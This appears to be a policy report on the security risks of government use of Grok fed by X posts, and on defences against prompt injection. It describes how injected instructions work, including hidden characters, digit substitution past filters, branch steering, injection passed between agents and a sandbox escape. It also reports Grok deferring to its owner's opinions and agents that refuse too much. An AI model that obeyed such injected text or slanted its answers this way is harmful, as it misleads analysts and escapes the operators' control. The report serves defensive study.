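The clearest case of an insider changing Grok came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, when somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorised, had bypassed its review process for prompts, and required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the person responsible.

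xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The first of these has lasted. GitHub still carries a collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and for the bot on X. The promises did not prevent the July 2025 episode, less than two months later.

Published prompts would also do little to help a government user unless they included the version the government uses, and the collection's description mentions only the assistant and the bot. The May change was easy to notice because the bot brought up South Africa when nobody had asked. A subtler change, such as an instruction to treat one country's official statements as slightly more reliable, might have gone unnoticed for months.

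Hosting makes a large difference to the risk from prompt edits. An employee who edits the prompt in xAI's own data centre affects every user there at once. If a classified network's operator controls the prompt, the edit would have to arrive in an update, where a reviewer could read it. An employee who alters the training data can affect users in both places, and the reviewer would see only a new file of weights.

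The owner's views can affect Grok's answers even if nobody orders it. In July 2025, Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. It seemed to stem from information in the model that xAI had built Grok and that Musk owned xAI. xAI soon changed the prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. A classified model with no access to X couldn't run that search, though its training might still bias its answers towards Musk's opinions.

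No public evidence shows that Musk or xAI has slanted the military's version of Grok, and SpaceX earns enough from government contracts to have good reason to avoid being caught slanting it. Common ownership of X and xAI could improve security. X can see where accounts sign in from and which ones share payment details, so it is better placed than an outside AI company to spot a network of fake accounts. It could then remove their posts from both search and training data. xAI does not mention doing this in its public description of its training filters.

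A government has few independent ways to check what the system shows it. If one company supplies the model, the posts and the ranking, asking Grok whether X has hidden an important post does not provide a second opinion.

### The flaws reported in November 2026

Security companies published several critical studies of Grok's commercial services in November 2026. All of them concern the software around the model, the part of a chatbot that varies most between hosts.

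SpaceXSI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) announced in August that Grok Build, which creates apps from a written description, was available on every Grok plan. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that the security company Claroc then found 37,571 of these apps online, and that anyone could open 35,578 of them (about 95%) without signing in. They were mostly simple apps such as games and calculators. About one in ten contained internal business or personal data, and Claroc rated the material in roughly 2% as serious.

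The cause was a default setting. When a user published an app from the paid account that Claroc tested, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. Opening a link makes the visitor's computer look up the app's address, and some services record such lookups in searchable databases, so outsiders could find even links that looked hard to guess. Claroc found 24 apps by staff at X and xAI, including an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency. xAI took those apps down, but Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026) reports that the company disputed Claroc's conclusions about the publishing process.

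The other flaw is closer to the attacks that matter on a government network. It affects Grok Bot, an agent that carries out long tasks on a cloud computer and can sign in to its user's other services. Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, reports that researchers at the security company Profero could escape the agent's isolated workspace with a single malicious command and gain full control of the server. An attacker could then steal saved logins, take over connected email and calendar accounts, and leave a backdoor that did not appear in the system's logs and still worked after the access keys were changed. Walla (2026), another Israeli site, reports eight flaws.

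According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), a researcher found that a coding tool also named Grok Build was sending customers' entire code repositories to storage controlled by xAI in July. The company promised to delete the data.

None of the reports says that these flaws affect GenAI.mil or a classified network. The exposed apps were on a public website, and the July uploads needed an internet connection. On a properly isolated network, only other users of that network could see a misconfigured app, though some of them might not be authorized to see its contents. An upload to xAI would fail.

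The Grok Bot flaw would carry over more easily if a government installed the same agent software, because once an attacker's post has brought in the malicious command, taking over the server doesn't require the internet. Isolation would stop the stolen logins from leaving, but the intruding code could still alter files on the server and hide from the logs investigators would rely on. It isn't known whether any government version uses this software, but buyers have reason to ask because SpaceXSI advertises "agentic coding tasks" to government customers.

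xAI's own support staff were careful with Grok Bot at first. They required a person to approve everything it wrote to their systems, SpaceXSI (2026) explains, and relaxed this as the results improved.

Profero reported its findings to xAI on August 24. By Kahan's account, the flaw was still unfixed more than 75 days and 240 software updates later. A vendor that runs its own service can repair it within hours, but xAI did not. A government that chose less isolated hosting to get quick repairs would need a contract that sets deadlines for them.

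## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

An agency can add defences at each stage between a post on X and the person who reads the chatbot's answer. The best current designs stop almost all injected instructions from triggering actions, but the chatbot usually completes fewer tasks as a result. None of them can establish whether a plainly worded post is true, so people have to check it against other sources.

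### Cleaning and labelling the feed

The agency first has to decide which posts to collect. It can accept posts only from a list of approved accounts, such as harbour authorities, news agencies and known local reporters. This keeps out attackers who open new accounts, but not those who hijack an approved one. It also excludes most eyewitnesses, including someone who films a missile strike.

The collector can then delete invisible characters from the text. This removes the kind of hidden instruction that worked on Grok in Rehberger's tests, and does almost no damage to English text. But Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of some words, so deleting it would damage posts from Iran. The collector therefore needs a list of permitted characters for each language.

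Cleaning does not remove instructions in visible text, and filters that look for suspicious wording are easy to evade. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers replaced some letters with digits. The altered instructions got past commercial filters up to 100% of the time, and the target model still followed them.

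The archive should also record each post's provenance, or where it came from: the account, the date the account opened, the time of posting, a link to the original and any earlier post it copies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences that withstand determined attackers tend to rely on things attackers can't easily change, such as provenance. An attacker can reword a post in seconds but has to wait years, or pay, for an account with a long history. The archive can also use these records to group copies, so that five reposts of one claim count as one source.

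Provenance helps only if it survives summarising. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a simple rule for this. Let W(*x*) be the set of people who could have written text *x*. If a text *z* draws on both *x* and *y*, then

W(*z*) = W(*x*) ∪ W(*y*),

which means that anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result. Under this rule, a daily summary based partly on X posts would keep the label "anyone on X" however many officers had edited it. An analyst who found the same claim in four government reports would see the label on all four.

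But the label spreads, and after a few months it might cover half the archive. Users would then start to ignore it, so somebody needs the authority to remove it from claims they have checked.

### Training the model and screening its input

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. They take an ordinary request with an attached document, plant an instruction in the document, and reward the model for answering the request instead of obeying the planted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an openly published model trained this way.

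Fixed attacks are a weak test of a defence because a real attacker who fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, used programs that repeatedly revised their attacks based on the results, and ran an online competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows the results for several that target prompt injection.

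| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks off text by trust; repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
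| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags any action that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a selected subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These percentages show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often the defences would fail in use. The attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how each attempt went, including a detector's confidence score. Someone posting into a one-way copy of X would get no such feedback, though they could practise on the public version of Grok. The team also tested the defences one at a time and on different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

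Detectors still catch careless attackers, but false alarms limit their use on a large feed. Suppose a million posts contain eight injections, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean posts. The detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and a reviewer would read more than a thousand flagged posts for each real injection.

Training has improved since then. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identified a flaw in the method behind Meta-SecAlign. That method penalises the model for straying too far from its original behaviour, so that it keeps its general abilities. But the original model obeys planted instructions, so the penalty partly preserves the fault. SecPO changes the target:

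desired answer to (request + poisoned document) = original model's answer to (request + clean document).

The team also trained on much stronger attacks, each the best of up to 240 attempts. It applied both changes to an open model with 27 billion weights and then gave attackers 800 attempts at each task. The attackers succeeded in 8.8% of tasks against this model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model did about as well as the original on nine tests of ordinary ability, so nearly all of the cost is the training, which the developer pays for.

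The format of the text also matters. *TRACER* (2026) reports that the same attacks succeeded 18% of the time in follow-up messages, where the model had been trained to resist them, but 53% of the time in retrieved text. In a small model that solved maths problems, training on retrieved text cut the success rate from 65.5% to 6.1%. A model trained to resist malicious web pages might therefore be more vulnerable to attacks in a classified archive that stores posts in another format, unless its developer also trains it on that format.

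OpenAI has automated the search for new attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trains against a changing group of defending models, so that each side has to keep improving. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and it used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. The team still writes that robustness "remains far from solved".

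A November 2026 test by Google DeepMind supports that judgement. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave a group of attacking agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios, and three leading open-weight models each did so in one. The team had switched off Google's defences outside the model and did not test Grok.

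The experiment's planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model couldn't resist them just by looking for obvious malice. Changing a port's status in a logistics report would look just as harmless. With 150 attempts per scenario, Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models but only 87% of those by another copy of Argon. An installed model can therefore become less secure as attackers get better tools, even if the model itself doesn't change.

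Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model is not enough. Google combines hardening with detectors and with limits on what the surrounding software may do. Of the three, the limits on software depend least on the model's judgement.

### Keeping the planning model away from the posts

Some designs split the work between two models to limit the damage when a post fools the model that reads it. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools but never sees the posts, which go to a reader that has no tools.

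CaMeL, developed at Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. Its planner writes a short program based only on the user's request and descriptions of the tools (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Special software then runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text, and checks a security policy before each use of a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that these checks depend on where the data came from rather than on recognising suspicious wording, so they also work against new attacks.

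Suppose an officer asks an agent to check the overnight posts about a port and update the logistics report if the port has closed. The planner might write something like this:

```
posts  = search_archive("port", since = "midnight")
result = reader(posts,
                status  = open / closed / unclear,
                sources = post numbers)
if result.status is closed:
    update_report(port_status = "closed", basis = result.sources)
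```

The search then returns ten posts. One contains a hidden instruction to report the port as closed and to delete a warning that the alternative port has no suitable crane. The instruction might fully deceive the reader, but the reader can return only one of three words and a list of post numbers. The program has no line that deletes warnings and the reader can't add one, so that half of the attack fails however the attacker words it.

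FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels for trust and secrecy. Everything taken from the posts is labelled "untrusted", as is anything the reader derives from it. A policy can then forbid untrusted data from changing the logistics report. The software would block the update or, if the operator prefers, hold it for the officer's approval. This is close to Biba's low-water-mark rule, except that the planner keeps its trusted status because it never reads the posts.

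FIDES can also make exceptions based on how much information a field can hold. A field with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so the three-way port status carries at most about 1.6 bits. That is far too little for a new instruction, but a free-text field could hold one. An operator might therefore let the planner see the status but not a written summary.

The secrecy label works in the other direction, letting data leave through a channel only if everyone who can see that channel is allowed to read the data. If the chatbot tried to put the ammunition ship's schedule into a search query on X, the software would block the query. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can still learn something from which actions the agent takes. For example, a sudden rise in permitted queries about one port would be revealing.

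These defences don't stop a false fact in a permitted field. The program already contains a line for a closed port, so the attacker only has to make the reader return "closed", and an ordinary false post with no hidden instruction might do that. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker picks a path within the legitimate plan. If the policy requires approval, the officer sees a request to record a closure, backed by a list of posts that may all be false.

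Chatbots that only answer questions get even less protection, because FIDES normally checks the policy before the agent uses a tool and treats the reply to the user as inconsequential, although an operator could check replies too. That makes sense for an office assistant, where the main danger is an unwanted payment or email, but in intelligence work the reply may be all the attacker wants to influence. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the model reading it return an empty summary. A social-media post could likewise make it return a slanted one.

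The separation can also fail when agents pass requests to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents correctly handled the database text as untrusted data. The second then included that text in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed private information to the attacker. The team fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately.

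In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and never with the fix. No attack succeeded against one of the models, GPT-5.5, even without these defences. The team warns that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

### The cost in completed tasks

These designs fail at some ordinary tasks because the planner must decide what to do before seeing the data. It can't work through a to-do list, for example, if it isn't allowed to read the list. Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that xAI also uses. With GPT-4o, the completion rate fell from 75% for an ordinary agent to 59% for FIDES on office tasks, from 70% to 41% on travel tasks, from 99% to 53% on banking tasks, and from 93% to 48% on tasks in the messaging service Slack.

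Other tests found similar or larger losses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on. A rival design completed roughly twice as many, partly because it let the programmer specify when the agent may trust outside data. *SecureClaw* (2026) also reports about twice CaMeL's completion rate for its own system, which lets the agent choose its next step after each result. However, that system did not stop every attack, whereas CaMeL did.

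Two recent designs had very small drawbacks. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts a separate worker agent for each use of a tool. The worker returns to the main agent only fields that match an agreed format. Kashyap and colleagues' Argus works inside the operating system. It compares the agent's actions, such as opening a file or a network connection, with what the user asked for, and stops only the actions that don't fit the request.

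| Design | Result against attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | No attack that broke the policy succeeded | 50%, down from 84% (average of the four task sets) | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 attacks succeeded | 29 of 97; SecureClaw completed 59 | *SecureClaw* |
| CaMeL in groups of agents | 0.2% succeeded | 21.6 percentage points fewer, on a separate set of tasks | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
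| AgentSys | 0.78% succeeded | 64.4%, against 63.5% without it | Wen and colleagues |
| Argus | Blocked 74.1% on average | Kept 96.8% to 98.4% | Kashyap and colleagues |

The loss seems to shrink as models improve. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, the loss with CaMeL was 13.4 percentage points instead of 21.6. The loss also depends on the task. Costa and colleagues counted only 5% of the office tasks as requiring the planner to see the data before choosing its next step, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Summarising posts and filling in a report seems closer to the office tasks, so an intelligence agency's loss might be smaller than these averages, though no public test has measured this.

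An agent that refuses too many tasks can also make security worse. If it won't act on a post, an impatient officer may paste the post into the request box, where the software treats it as a trusted instruction.

Preventing leaks is easier if the agency knows exactly what must not get out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that output filtering, which checks an answer before releasing it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. But the attackers in that test typed their instructions directly instead of hiding them in retrieved text, and a paraphrase can get past an output filter.

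### Procedures around the chatbot

An agency could keep the feed off the classified network and send across only reviewed summaries. The model that reads X would run on an unclassified network. For each claim, it would fill in a short record with the place, the time, the number of apparently independent accounts and links to the posts. An officer would check the record before a cross-domain solution passed it to the classified network. No public document shows whether the Pentagon does this.

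An injected instruction that hijacked the reading model would then have no access to secret files. It could still distort the record, so the officer needs the links. This defence mainly requires time and staff. Reviewing three hundred records a day at two minutes each would take ten hours, and the officer would get tired and miss things. Searches would still leave the unclassified network, so analysts would have to avoid revealing secret interests through their questions.

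Of these defences, only independent confirmation tests whether a claim is true. Suppose false posts about a port fool the chatbot 30% of the time, and a satellite image misleads an analyst 5% of the time. If the two errors are independent, both happen 1.5% of the time. A news report based on the same posts would add no protection.

Waiting for a second source can be dangerous in the first hour of an attack, so whether an agency must wait should depend on what it is about to do. One unconfirmed post could justify sending a drone to look at a port, but not diverting a ship or adding a building to a target list.

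Limiting an agent's tools and memory reduces the damage when other defences fail. An agent that only writes summaries doesn't need permission to edit the logistics report or to keep every post it has read. Wen and colleagues found that in tasks with four steps, an instruction planted in the first step hijacked an undefended agent 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the second step and 5.9% for the third. An early instruction has more chances to work because the model rereads it at every later step. Removing raw posts from the context once the agent has extracted what it needs prevents this rereading.

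Memory that lasts between sessions needs expiry dates, particularly for temporary facts such as a blocked channel. There is little evidence on how well such limits work. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks that persist across sessions.

Logs can help undo an attack if they record which posts each answer relied on. An operator who learns that a post was false can then find every answer, report and stored memory that used it and restore the earlier versions. The logs would contain secrets and take up a lot of storage. Actions already taken because of the false post, such as changing a ship's course, would also be much harder to reverse than a report.

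### Testing new models, and the case for speed

An agency should attack each new model in the agency's own set-up before giving it access to anything important, because the vendor's results may not apply there. It should also plant plausible false posts and measure how often the model repeats them, which an injection test doesn't cover.

To be 95% confident that an attack's true success rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials in which the attack never succeeds. That result covers only the kinds of attack tested. Because attackers improve, the agency should repeat the tests on models it has already installed. Testers also need to check separately for backdoors, which current methods often miss.

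The NSA's AI security centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners addressed part of this problem in *AI Data Security* (May 2025). It covers data for running AI systems as well as for training them, so it could apply to a live feed. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three main concerns as the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. The first of the guidance's ten steps is to check that sources provide trusted, reliable and accurate data. An agency could verify that a post came from X, but it couldn't vouch for the accuracy of what millions of strangers post.

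CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that owners of national security systems "are encouraged to review" the guide, whose recommendations are not binding. New Zealand's rule on data diodes is compulsory, but a diode is simple to specify and inspect. A rule that a chatbot must not be misled would be far harder to write or enforce.

The Pentagon wants new models quickly, as Hegseth's January 2026 speech and Stanley's declaration made clear. It argues that better models do more useful work and that a long approval process leaves troops with outdated ones.

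Approving new models quickly can also improve security. In the Google DeepMind test, with 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 3% of scenarios, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 31%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34% and Gemini 4 Argon in 87%. Argon is not a Flash model, so its lead may not come only from being newer. Still, an agency that took a year to approve each version could leave its users with one much less resistant to attack.

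A newer version of a chatbot still needs testing. In xAI's tests, attacks succeeded far more often on Grok 4.20 than on Grok 4.1, so an agency that installed the update automatically might have made its chatbot easier to hijack.

The agency could get some of the benefit of adopting a new model quickly by introducing it in stages. For the first few weeks, the new version could answer low-risk questions alongside the old one, without permission to edit files or use targeting data, while testers continued to attack it. That would require enough hardware to run both versions. The agency should also keep the old weights so that it can switch back within hours if the new version fails.
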